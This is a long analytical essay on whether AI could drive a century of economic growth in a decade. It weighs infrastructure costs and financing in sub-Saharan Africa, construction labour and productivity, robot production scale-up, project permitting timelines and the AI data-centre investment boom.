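The next table shows the cost of these additions, using round unit costs and assuming that solar panels supply the new electricity. The panels cost 700 dollars per kilowatt, close to the recent world average for large plants. Batteries add 300 dollars and power lines 400. A kilowatt of panels in a sunny country produces about 1,750 kWh a year, so the region would need about 2,600 GW. For comparison, China had 1,022 watts of renewable capacity per person in 2023, according to ESMAP's *China*. The same capacity per person would come to 1,700 GW for the region's future population.

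| System | Assumed cost | Ten-year bill | First year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $1,400 per kilowatt | $3.6 trillion | $100 billion | $850 billion |
| Paved roads | $800,000 per km | $1.0 trillion | $50 billion | $160 billion |
| Sanitation | $400 per person | $0.2 trillion | $13 billion | $30 billion |
| Urban homes | $25,000 each | $3.5 trillion | $200 billion | $540 billion |
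| Total | | $8.3 trillion | $363 billion | $1,580 billion |

The total is more affordable than it looks against the region's current GDP of about 2 trillion dollars a year, because at 20 per cent annual growth GDP would reach about 12 trillion dollars in the tenth year. The four systems would take 18 per cent of GDP in the first year and 13 per cent in the tenth. Without housing, the share would stay close to 8 per cent throughout.

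That is close to published estimates. The World Bank's *Infrastructure in Africa* puts the region's needs at 7.1 per cent of GDP a year until 2030, about twice what it has been spending. *Beyond the Gap* (Rozenberg and Fay, 2019) gives a range of 2 to 8 per cent for low- and middle-income countries, depending on the goals and policies governments choose.

Those estimates are for growth far below 20 per cent, though. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the African Union estimate that Africa could double its GDP before 2040 by spending 155 billion dollars a year on infrastructure, or 5.6 per cent of GDP (Real Asset Insight, *Infrastructure investment vital to Africa’s economic growth but financing gaps remain*, 2026). Current spending is about 83 billion. Doubling GDP in 15 years means growth of 4.7 per cent a year.

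Electricity shows the same difference between meeting basic needs and supporting a richer economy. e-mc2.gr's *$15bn a year needed to reach universal electricity access in Africa* puts the cost of giving every African access at 15 billion dollars a year. That is a small fraction of the cost of power in the table, because access requires little electricity. Energize's *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected* reports that about 600 million people in the region have no access, and that newly connected households often use less than 50 kWh per person a year. The Brazilian level is 60 times as much.

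The bill also leaves out most of what a growing economy needs, including factories, offices, lorries, ports, schools, hospitals and repairs. If each extra unit of yearly output takes 3.5 units of capital, close to the East Asian ratio, growth of 20 per cent would require total investment of about 70 per cent of GDP. That is close to the 76 per cent required for a century of growth in a decade. AI might greatly reduce the amount of capital needed, but even if it halved the requirement, the region would have to invest 35 per cent of GDP, compared with about 20 per cent now.

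### Where the money would come from

The region also saves roughly a fifth of its GDP, so it has little to spare for a building boom. Governments pay for most infrastructure, and they collect only about 15 per cent of GDP in tax. Spending 8 per cent of GDP on power, roads and sanitation would use more than half of that revenue. Aid is about 3 per cent of GDP and is falling.

Governments in the region already spend 18 per cent of their revenue on external debt payments, double the 9 per cent they spent in 2017, according to Channels Television's *World Bank Urges Smarter Growth Strategies* (2026). The World Bank (2025) found that the number of countries in debt distress or at high risk of it rose from eight in 2014 to 23 in 2025, nearly half the region. Most governments also run deficits, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the median deficit to widen to 3.2 per cent of GDP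 in 2026, as Nairametrics' *IMF projects Sub-Saharan Africa fiscal deficit at 3.2% in 2026* (2026) reports.

Borrowing more is expensive. Kenya had to offer investors more than 10 per cent on a dollar bond in February 2024, and many governments pay even more to borrow at home than abroad, according to African Leadership Magazine's *IMF Sounds Alarm, But Africa Must Lead Its Own Fiscal Path*. High interest rates add most to the cost of long-lived projects, such as a solar plant that costs 700 dollars per kilowatt and lasts 25 years. At 4 per cent interest, the plant has to earn 2.6 cents for every kWh it produces. At 12 per cent it has to earn 5.1 cents, almost twice as much, though panels in Africa may well get more sun.

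Fast growth would solve much of the debt problem if it came. Suppose a government owes 57 per cent of GDP, the regional median, and borrows another 10 per cent of GDP each year for building. It pays 8 per cent interest after inflation and adds the interest to the debt. If the economy grows by 20 per cent a year, the debt reaches about 85 per cent of GDP after ten years, which is high but probably bearable. If growth stays at 4 per cent, the debt reaches about 200 per cent, and the government would almost certainly default before then.

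Lenders would have to believe in the growth before seeing it, and they would have other places to put their money. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post on the blog ChatGDP by someone who makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries, predicts that capital will flow from poorer countries to richer ones during an AI boom, which would raise interest rates in poor countries further. Private companies could finance some of the power stations and homes because they can charge the users, but rural roads and toilets for poor households rarely earn back their cost.

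### How quickly a country can build well

Excluding housing, yearly spending in the table rises to about 1 trillion dollars, roughly 15 times what the region spends on infrastructure now. Countries are limited not only by money but also by what economists call absorptive capacity, which is how much investment a country can carry out in a period before waste and cost rise sharply. A roads ministry needs engineers to check designs, lawyers to settle land claims and inspectors to visit sites. If its budget doubles but its staff doesn't, it will approve weaker projects and catch fewer mistakes. If there are few capable contractors, they can also raise their prices.

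There is some evidence that this happens. *On the Capacity to Absorb Public Investment* (Gurara, Kpodar and colleagues, 2021) compared the unit costs of road projects across developing countries. Costs fell at first as public investment rose, but started to climb when investment neared 10 per cent of GDP, or about 7 per cent in countries that managed it badly. *Too Much and Too Fast?* (Presbitero, 2016) found that World Bank projects were less likely to succeed when the government was investing unusually heavily.

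In 24 countries in the region, governments spent much less on infrastructure projects in 2009–15 than they had set aside, according to the World Bank's *Why We Need to Close the Infrastructure Gap in Sub-Saharan Africa*. Their infrastructure spending averaged 2 per cent of GDP. Weak administration could explain the underspending, but late payments from the treasury or unrealistic budgets could produce the same figures.

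The evidence has weaknesses. The effect Presbitero found was small, and investment booms tend to follow a rise in oil or metal prices or come just before an election, so bad projects may reflect how governments choose to spend easy money rather than the speed of building. Waste also limits growth in this way only if the wasted share rises with spending. A government that has always wasted half its road budget has half the roads it paid for, so the next billion enlarges its network by the same percentage as it would in a country that wasted nothing.

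Countries can also bring in capacity from outside. Chinese firms have built many of Africa's recent railways and dams with their own engineers. AI could add similar capacity for office work, giving a ministry with 20 engineers the equivalent of 2,000 to check its drawings and bids. This is a strong argument for Amodei's side, because AI should be able to solve a shortage of skilled planners. But no country in these studies came close to increasing spending 15-fold in ten years, so nobody knows where the next limit would appear.

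#### Africa's last infrastructure drive

African governments have already tried to speed up growth by building infrastructure. A 2010 World Bank study estimated that poor infrastructure was reducing the continent's growth per person by 2.2 percentage points a year, and that closing the gap would cost 93 billion dollars a year. Five years later, Engineering News reported in *Infrastructure gap closure key to Africa’s double-digit growth* that the economist Jeffrey Sachs had called for growth of at least 10 per cent a year, supported by large investments in power, roads and broadband. Low interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis and new lenders in China made a building boom possible.

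Income per person grew by nearly 40 per cent between 1994 and 2014, but after that output barely kept up with population. In *Africa’s Infrastructure-Led Growth Experiment Is Faltering*, the Kenyan economist David Ndii (2022) argues that the new railways, ports and power stations left countries with debts and did little to attract private investment. Foreign direct investment fell from 3.1 per cent of GDP in 2008 to 1.7 per cent in 2020.

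Kenya is Ndii's main example. In 2013 a new government planned to add 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity to the existing 1,800 within four years. After two years capacity had reached 2,800 megawatts, but customers needed only 1,900. Planners later estimated that the country would need 6,640 megawatts in 2037, slightly less than the government had hoped to have by 2017. Electricity bills rose sharply, supply became less reliable and the electricity distributor got into financial trouble. Ethiopia planned to go from 4,300 megawatts in 2017 to more than 14,000 by 2025. Ndii estimated that its people's electricity use required only about 2,200.

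Kenya had too few paying customers, wires and factories to use all the electricity its power stations could produce, even though most Kenyans used very little. If a government built the 4,990 TWh system before people had the income to use it, it could repeat this problem on a much larger scale. Building it afterwards would hold growth back, so planners would have to get the order roughly right across many industries at once.

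Ndii also notes that the 2010 study credited infrastructure with about 1 percentage point of yearly growth per person between 1990 and 2005, nearly all of it from telecommunications, meaning mobile phones. He doubts that roads and power would have the same effect. Bangladesh supports his case, because it ranked below Kenya for infrastructure but built a clothing industry with over 4 million workers, while Kenya's employed about 50,000. Ndii would spend the money on raising farm productivity instead.

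His evidence shows that infrastructure on its own doesn't start a boom, but it is weaker evidence that infrastructure wouldn't limit one. Commodity prices fell steeply in 2014, which would have slowed many African economies whatever they had built, and a port or a railway may take decades to pay off. Bangladesh grew with poor roads and power supply, but only to lower-middle-income status, far below China's present income.

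### Ways around the building

Optimists can reply that poor countries don't have to copy everything rich ones built, which economists call leapfrogging. The standard example is the mobile phone. African countries never had to run copper wires to every house, because phone masts provided service with lower fixed costs. The IMF paper *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) credits this change with connecting isolated traders to larger markets. Amodei points out that mobile phones spread through the market without help from charities.

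Phones don't replace any of the four systems, but they help with power. Millions of households use mobile money to pay for solar panels in small instalments. Phones can also deliver lessons, medical advice and farming tips from AI. But according to ChatGDP, smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, even though they cost much less than most industrial machines.

ChatGDP expects machines that do people's jobs to arrive later still. Suppose a robot costs 50,000 dollars a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs 65,000, but not in Lilongwe, in Malawi, where a worker costs 2,000. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, they become worthwhile about ten years later:

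Delay = 3 years × log₂(10) ≈ 10 years

ChatGDP's central estimate of the delay is also ten years, based partly on how long poor countries took to use earlier technologies intensively. A delay that long would take up Amodei's whole window for anything that depends on automation, but it wouldn't apply to cheap imports such as vaccines or solar panels.

#### Solar panels

Imported solar panels are the best answer to the electricity constraint. Pakistan, where GDP per person is about 1,500 dollars, as in sub-Saharan Africa, imported around 17 GW of panels in 2024, mainly because households and firms wanted to escape expensive grid power. At the same rate per person, sub-Saharan Africa would install about 90 GW a year, more than the 70 GW it would need in the first year of the dream scenario. If it kept this up for a decade, electricity use would rise to about 1,300 kWh per person, almost four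 times today's level but less than half the target. Chinese factories already make far more panels than the region could use.

Africa hasn't yet followed Pakistan. The whole continent imported about 15 GW of solar panels in the year to June 2025, a record. But pv magazine's *Slow progress on access to electricity in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) reports that the IEA expected new electricity connections in the region to stay broadly flat in 2025 because of heavy debts and high borrowing costs. Many more households are buying solar systems, but most of these are lanterns or panels of up to 10 watts, which the IEA considers too small to count as access. A 10-watt panel produces about 17 kWh a year. Most new connections still come from the grid or from small local networks, which need workers to string the wires.

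#### Toilets and building materials

Households can also have safe sanitation without a sewer. UNICEF counts a septic tank or pit latrine as safely managed if the waste stays safely in the ground or goes to a treatment plant. This makes the target of 51 million people a year more realistic in villages and small towns. A crowded city may have no room to bury the waste safely, in which case lorries or pipes have to take it away.

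Cheaper materials would help housing most, and roads less. If materials make up half the cost of a home and AI-designed cement or panels halved their price, a 25,000-dollar home would cost 18,750. That would save nearly 900 billion dollars over the ten years. But factories would first have to be built or converted to make the new materials, and cement is too heavy to ship cheaply over long distances. Power lines, pipes and treatment plants would also become cheaper, but by less if most of their cost is digging and installation.

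#### Better planning

The AI economic advisers in Amodei's scenario would help all four systems. *Summary to Background Paper 7*, an infrastructure study, reports that African governments often let roads fall apart and then rebuild them, at several times the cost of repairing them in time. An AI adviser that tracked the condition of every road could identify which ones a ministry should repair this year. An AI adviser could also have compared Kenya's 5,000-megawatt plan with the country's actual demand.

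Rozenberg and Fay find that with the right policies, low- and middle-income countries could reach goals such as universal water, sanitation and electricity while spending 4.5 per cent of GDP a year on new infrastructure, compared with up to 8 per cent under other choices. But a better forecast helps only if ministers are willing to act on it. Kenya's government went ahead with its plan for 6,800 megawatts even though its own forecasts at the time showed that the country wouldn't need that much until at least 2024.

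#### Health and other services

Some of the largest benefits would need little construction. Amodei's most confident prediction for poor countries is that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest within 5 to 10 years. A single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to distribute than treatment for every infection, and scientists might eliminate a disease by altering the mosquitoes that carry it. Healthier people can work and learn more. Better vaccines for cholera and typhoid would also make poor sanitation less deadly.

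The World Bank has a similar kind of progress in mind when it talks about a century in a decade. In August, its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) said AI could let developing countries do in ten years what might otherwise take a hundred. According to the Oman Observer, the report behind it applies the phrase to medical, legal, educational and farming services. The bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said these countries could use small, cheap AI tools and didn't need big data centres. But they still need some power and internet access, and nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity.

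Schindler and colleagues at the IMF estimate that AI, if widely adopted, could add up to nearly half a percentage point to the region's yearly growth, or about 4 per cent to its GDP after ten years. Under current conditions they expect about a tenth as much. They had far weaker AI in mind than Amodei does, so their estimate doesn't refute his scenario. But after ten years of 20 per cent growth, the region's GDP would be more than four times what it would be at today's growth rate. Free expert advice would have to add vastly more than they estimate to account for much of that difference.

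## Who would do the building, and how long projects take

Even with free designs and plenty of money, a country needs enough people to do the building. At the start of 2026, American construction firms employed 8.3 million people, or 5.2 per cent of everyone on a payroll, according to the trade body Associated General Contractors of America (2026). That is about 24 for every thousand residents, not counting the self-employed.

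Poorer countries can have more builders per person than richer ones. South Africa, a middle-income country, had 1.33 million builders in 2025, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026), or about 21 per thousand people. India, which is much poorer, has roughly 70 million, or nearly 50 per thousand, but most of them work with few machines and produce far less each.

Skilled people are scarcer. The Project Management Institute, which certifies project managers, expects sub-Saharan Africa's demand for construction project professionals to rise from about 260,000 in 2025 to more than 410,000 in 2035 (Njaaga, 2026, *Africa will need 150,000 construction managers by 2035, says report*). Demand would grow by less than 5 per cent a year, whereas Amodei's dream scenario would raise the region's infrastructure spending about 15-fold. AI could do much of these managers' paperwork, but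 somebody would still have to run the sites.

### Shortages and training

American contractors already find it hard to hire. The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) reported that 87 per cent of firms had openings for craft workers (people in hourly site trades). Half of those firms found the jobs harder to fill than a year earlier. Electricians were the hardest to find. Of all firms, 42 per cent said worker shortages had delayed their projects, more than cited any other cause.

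The association lobbies for more training money and easier immigration, so it has a reason to stress shortages. Official figures suggest that workers are scarce, but not desperately so. Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026) reports that unemployment in construction was 3.6 per cent in October, compared with 4.1 per cent overall, and that the industry had added 124,000 jobs in a year. Hourly pay rose by 4.3 per cent in the year to September, according to Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). Pay would probably be rising much faster if firms were desperate for workers.

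Many new recruits only replace people who leave. Associated Builders and Contractors, another trade group, estimated that the industry needed 349,000 new workers in 2026 and would need 456,000 in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). The group attributed most of the 2026 figure to retirements.

A labourer can start work after a few days of instruction, but an American electrician or plumber usually spends four or five years as an apprentice, including several hundred hours of classes. Firms can shorten training by splitting a skilled trade into simple jobs, as American shipyards did during the Second World War. Someone can learn to pull cable through a new warehouse in weeks, but finding a fault in an old hospital's wiring takes much more experience.

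### Five times as much building

Suppose the United States wanted to build five times as much each year by the end of a decade. Building would have to grow by 17.5 per cent a year, which is still slower than the 22 per cent needed to fit a century of growth into ten years. At present productivity the industry would need

8.3 million × 5 = 41.5 million workers

That is 33 million more than it has now, and would take construction from 5 per cent of today's payroll jobs to 26 per cent. Associated Builders and Contractors uses a rule of thumb that each extra billion dollars of construction spending requires about 3,450 more workers, according to Roofing Contractor. The country spends roughly 2.2 trillion dollars a year on construction, so spending five times as much would add 8.8 trillion dollars and require a similar number of extra workers, about 30 million.

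The industry would have to add almost 1.5 million people in the first year, about 12 times as many as it added in the past year, and 6 million in the tenth. It would also have to replace everyone who retired.

Training time alone doesn't rule out a rapid increase in the number of electricians. If every qualified electrician taught one apprentice at a time for four years, and nobody retired, the number of electricians would double every four years and rise fivefold in a little over nine. But nearly every electrician would have to teach from the first day, and millions of people would have to want the job.

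### Retraining people who lose their jobs to AI

The recruits might be workers whom AI has displaced from other jobs. By the Anthropic Institute's definition, about 98 million Americans work in cognitive occupations. If AI displaced a third of these workers, there would be enough people to fill all 33 million building jobs.

They would have to retrain first, and a country can train only so many people at once. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models what happens when AI displaces workers faster than that. The share of work that machines eventually take over stays the same, and only the speed changes. Displaced workers join a queue, and the rate at which they finish retraining is

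Finishers per year = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here Z is the most people the system can retrain in a year, U is the number in the queue, and ρ is the rate at which each person would finish if there were no crowding. If Z is 100 and ρ is 1, people finish at a rate of 63 a year when the queue is 100 and 95 a year when it is 300. Tripling the queue therefore halves each person's chance of finishing soon. Some people give up waiting and leave the workforce, often through early retirement or disability benefits.

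Levy Yeyati compares a slow case, in which AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual use, with a fast case, in which it takes 4.4 years. The retraining system can handle 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year, just enough for the peak of the slow case. At the peak of the fast case, AI displaces about 8.7 per cent of the workforce a year, more than three times what the system can handle. The share of displaced workers who leave the workforce for good rises from 8 to 26 per cent.

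Each person who joins the queue also makes everyone else wait longer. At the peak of the slow case, one more displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Employers don't pay that cost, so they may automate sooner than is best for society.

The model is a weak argument against fast growth itself. The faster transition gains more output than it loses if AI eventually raises labour productivity by 12 per cent, which is very little compared with a century of progress. The model also leaves out the building boom. It assumes that newcomers push down wages in the sectors they join, but a boom would raise builders' pay and give people a reason to keep training. AI tutors might also expand the training system, whose capacity Levy Yeyati holds fixed.

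But even at full capacity, the system could retrain only about 4.2 million people a year, or 2.6 per cent of payroll workers. It would need eight years to produce 33 million builders, even if it trained nobody for any other job. Many recruits would also leave. In the contractors' survey, 83 per cent of firms had lost some new site workers within 90 days. Firms most often blamed mistaken expectations about the work, followed by its physical demands, then travel or scheduling. Former office workers might find such conditions even harder to accept.

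### Why builders produce no more than they used to

The country would need fewer recruits if each builder produced more, but output per builder in the United States has fallen. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reports that value added (sales minus the cost of materials and services from other firms) per construction worker was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970, after inflation. Until the late 1960s, construction productivity had grown at least as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. Manufacturing output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

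The measured decline in construction productivity may be a statistical error, since most of it comes from the price index used to remove inflation. After 1970 the construction index rose by 5.5 per cent a year, while prices in the whole economy rose by 3.4 per cent. When Goolsbee and Syverson use the economy-wide index instead, the decline disappears and construction productivity grows almost as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy.

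That doesn't prove that the construction index is wrong, because prices would also rise faster if builders really had become less efficient. So Goolsbee and Syverson looked for other causes.

| Possible explanation | What the data show |
|---|---|
| Builders had too little equipment | Their capital stock rose 7.8-fold after 1950, compared with 6.5-fold in the whole economy |
| Statisticians miscounted the workers | Three separate counts agree closely, and none changes course in the late 1960s |
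| Materials became more expensive | Their prices rose about as fast as prices in general |
| Wages rose faster | Builders' pay grew only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than average |
| Firms took larger profits | The average margin grew by less than 2 percentage points in 70 years |

They also counted homes, which avoids the need for price indices. Builders of detached houses completed 2.63 homes per employee a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Because the houses got bigger, floor area per employee still rose by about 0.5 per cent a year, a quarter of the rate at which output per worker grew in the whole economy. For blocks of flats, floor area per employee showed no clear trend.

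Floor area doesn't capture other improvements, such as better insulation. The Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline* cites an estimate by the economists Daniel Garcia and Raven Molloy that unmeasured gains in quality add at most 0.5 percentage points a year to construction productivity growth. With that and some smaller corrections, productivity would be flat instead of falling. The evidence that productivity has not grown in half a century is therefore strong, but the 40 per cent fall is less certain.

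Other countries have done only a little better. Goolsbee and Syverson found that output per construction worker fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries they studied. The average gain was 0.4 per cent a year, compared with 1.6 per cent for those countries' whole economies.

#### Land-use rules and small firms

Productivity in construction doesn't have to stagnate. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) traces the number of homes started per American construction worker back to 1900. It barely changed until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell. While it was rising, it often grew faster than the number of cars produced per car worker. NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* reports that the number of homes built per worker is now back near its 1930s level, while the number of cars produced per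 employee has risen from 4.8 in 1939 to about 25.

D'Amico and colleagues blame the fall in productivity on land-use rules, which multiplied at about the time it began. In their model, a large project is less likely to win approval than a small one, so builders propose smaller projects. A manager can supervise two sites with a hundred houses each more easily than a hundred sites with two houses each, so firms also stay small. Small firms gain little from inventing a better method, because they have few houses to use it on.

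Several facts fit this account. Firms with fewer than five employees provide two fifths of the jobs in building new detached houses, but only 2 per cent of manufacturing jobs. Home builders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per worker as those with fewer than 20. The largest builders of the 1960s built thousands of houses on single sites of more than 5,000 acres, whereas the typical site in a recent sample was seven acres. After 1970, patents per employee rose sharply in manufacturing and declined in construction.

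The direct evidence on regulation is weaker. Revenue per employee is only about 5 per cent lower in places with much stricter rules (roughly the difference between Atlanta and San Francisco). That is small beside a 40 per cent fall, although a comparison between cities would miss the effect of rules that tightened everywhere. Productivity has also stagnated in countries with quite different planning laws.

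Another explanation is that every site has its own soil, weather and neighbours, so builders can't repeat the same task the way a factory does. This may help explain why construction lags behind manufacturing, but sites varied just as much before 1970, when productivity was rising. Goolsbee and Syverson add that work doesn't shift towards more productive builders. States with more productive construction industries have not gained a larger share of the country's building, and some evidence suggests they have lost share.

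#### What this means for AI

Since 1970, builders have gained computer-aided design, laser levels, cordless tools and mobile phones, yet output per worker has not clearly risen. Better technology elsewhere in the economy evidently doesn't reach building sites by itself. AI could design an excellent factory-made house, but if D'Amico and colleagues are right, builders would still lack sites large enough to make the factory profitable.

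Reform could greatly reduce the number of workers needed. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that home builders would be about 60 per cent more productive if their firms were as large as manufacturers, assuming that size causes half of the productivity gap between large and small firms. If the whole industry gained as much, a fivefold rise in building would take 26 million workers instead of 41.5 million, which is still nearly 18 million more than the industry has now.

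### Robot builders

Binder and others who expect an industrial explosion would fill these jobs with robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how quickly factories could make them. They assumed that robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so demand was almost unlimited and money did not limit production.

Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but it started from almost nothing, and most of the robots were for research and marketing. Factories also made 570,000 robotic arms, a mature product whose output takes about eight years to double.

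Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how much a surge in demand can speed up production. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year, before and after demand jumped.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
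| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They then imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027, when factories might be making 200,000 humanoid robots a year. Three years of growth at wartime rates would raise production to 10 to 30 million a year.

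A shortage of parts would probably keep production below the top of that range. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, which are gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year and each robot uses six of that type, so current supply would support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. Motors would become scarce only at about 4.5 million robots, and cameras and batteries at much higher numbers. Reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, so Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million robots a year.

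New factories for humanoid robots would also take time to build. A car plant, the closest comparison, takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Carmakers can convert an existing plant in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take only about 40,000 workers, so a shortage of builders would hardly slow robot production.

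Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusually good luck. They assume people run the expansion and mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, so later growth could be faster.

If each robot worked two shifts a day and did as much per shift as a person, 17 million robots could do the work of the 33 million builders the United States would lack. Factories making 10 million robots a year could supply them in less than two years, provided that none went to other countries or industries.

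The world would take longer. It has roughly 250 million construction workers, so building five times as much would require another billion workers, or 500 million robots. If robot production started at 10 million in 2031 and doubled every year, the total would pass 500 million in 2036. That is nearly nine years after robots first became capable of the work, which is most of a compressed century.

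#### Construction robots in 2026

The robots would also have to be able to do the work. Denain and Rivière wrote in April that most humanoids couldn't yet do much useful work. Contractors can already buy or hire construction robots, but these are specialised machines for jobs such as printing a building's layout on the floor, drilling holes in ceilings, tying steel reinforcing bars, laying blocks or finishing plasterboard walls. The American power company AES uses a robot called Maximo to lift solar panels into place.

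These machines suit large, open sites where the same task comes up thousands of times. People still prepare the site, move the machine around and finish the awkward corners. A robot that drills ceilings can't help the plumber, so a contractor would need dozens of different machines to replace a whole crew. A capable humanoid would do many of these jobs itself, so the optimists' case depends more on general-purpose robots than on gradual improvements to today's machines.

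Builders could also make the work easier for robots by moving more of it into factories. In 2015 the Chinese company Broad assembled a 57-storey tower in Changsha in 19 working days, after spending several months making the modules. Eleven years later, builders still put up most towers with conventional methods, so speed alone has not persuaded developers and regulators to switch.

### From plan to finished project

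Work on site takes up only part of the time a project needs. The table gives rough durations in years for large projects in the United States and similar countries. The housing scheme listed has a few hundred homes.

| Step | Transmission line | Major road | Housing scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | 1–2 | 2–3 | 0.5–1 |
| Permits | 3–5 | 3–5 | 1–3 |
| Buying land or rights to use it | 1–2 | 1–2 | 0.5–1 |
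| Procurement (choosing contractors and ordering equipment) | 1–2 | 0.5–1 | 0.25–0.5 |
| Construction | 2–3 | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Commissioning (testing and handover) | 0.5 | Under 0.25 | Under 0.25 |
| Total if nothing overlaps | 8.5–14.5 | 9–15 | 4–10 |

Individual projects vary widely, and developers often save time by running steps at the same time. But permits can easily take longer than construction. Developers began planning SunZia, a 550-mile power line through New Mexico and Arizona, in 2006. Construction didn't start until 2023 and took less than three years. Part of the delay came from a dispute with the military over a route near a missile range.

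Large American projects that need federal approval often require an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of the likely harm and the alternatives. According to Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Strengthening America's Economic Dynamism* (2024), preparing one took 3.4 years on average in the 1990s and has recently taken 4.8 years. Computers improved enormously in the meantime, so slow analysis can't be the main cause of the increase. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for most of these studies, though agencies can extend it.

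More intelligence would speed up every step, but by very different amounts.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Drawings, cost estimates and comparison of routes | Ground surveys and agreement on what to build |
| Permits | Writing and checking applications | Public consultation, court cases and wildlife surveys in the right season |
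| Land | Finding owners and valuing plots | Owners who refuse to sell, and legal rights of appeal |
| Procurement | Comparing bids and drafting contracts | Factory queues for equipment such as transformers |
| Construction | Scheduling and spotting mistakes early | Physical work, bad weather, settling ground and curing concrete |
| Commissioning | Analysing test results | Running the equipment long enough to find faults |

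Contractors expect AI to help most with office work. In the association's survey, 67 per cent named estimating and bidding among the areas where AI would affect their firm most, and 62 per cent named scheduling and planning.

Physical processes such as the hardening of concrete often delay construction less than people might expect. Engineers usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, but crews can often continue building within a few days, and road workers use mixes that harden overnight. Soft ground takes longer, since an embankment built on it may need months to settle before crews can lay a road on top. Even so, Tesla's factory in Shanghai produced its first trial cars eight months after work on the site began.

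If each stage takes the midpoint of its range, a transmission line takes 11.5 years. Suppose AI cuts planning from 18 months to three and permitting from four years to two, and also saves six months on land, three on procurement and six on construction. The line then takes seven years. If robots also halve the remaining construction time, it takes six years, half of which go to permits and land.

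Long projects delay the start of a boom, but they don't have to slow growth permanently, because a country can build many at once. If developers began a seven-year project in the third year of a compressed decade, it would open in the tenth. By then it would be badly out of date, because technology advancing at ten times the usual speed would have made 70 years' worth of progress. Binder's main estimate, which assumes about a year of building, leaves out most of this delay.

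Governments can remove some of the delay when they want to. After a fire destroyed part of the I-95 motorway in Philadelphia in June 2023, the governor of Pennsylvania declared an emergency and suspended the usual procedures. Crews working around the clock reopened the road in 12 days with a temporary surface. When a motorway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, the state opened a permanent replacement in less than 14 months. Both projects restored a road that people already relied on, so nobody had to choose a new route or persuade the people living along it to accept a road.

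## What the data-centre boom shows about building at speed

Builders of AI data centres have more customers than they can serve and have had little trouble raising money, so their boom is the best current test of how fast physical capital can grow when money and demand are plentiful. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the United States will invest 10.3 trillion dollars in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year.

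### The size of the boom

Engineers measure a data centre's size by the electric power it can draw. A one-gigawatt (GW) data centre can draw about the output of a large nuclear reactor and costs roughly 41 billion dollars by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. Chips and other computing equipment account for 28 billion of that, the building for 11 billion and the power connection for 2 billion.

He expects American builders to complete 183 GW by 2032, which would cost 7.5 trillion dollars at that price. The rest of the 10.3 trillion comes from rising costs and from early spending on another 118 GW that would open after 2032. The total could be smaller, since at least one recent site cost over a fifth less per gigawatt than he assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost 35 billion dollars for about 1.1 GW, or 32 billion per gigawatt.

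In Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, a podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh compared the boom with earlier ones in the United States.

| Boom | Average investment per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Electrification | 0.5% |
| Canals | 0.66% |
| Highways, 1950s | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre-optic cable | 1.1% |
| Railways, 1870–1890 | 2.2% |
| AI data centres, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% |

He warned that the historical figures are rough and don't all measure the same things. The railway figure, for example, leaves out locomotives and carriages, while the AI figure includes chips. Excluding computing equipment, spending on the AI boom would average about 1.2 per cent of GDP, close to the figure for highways and about half that for railways. The boom is still enormous, but most of the money buys machines that wear out or become obsolete within several years.

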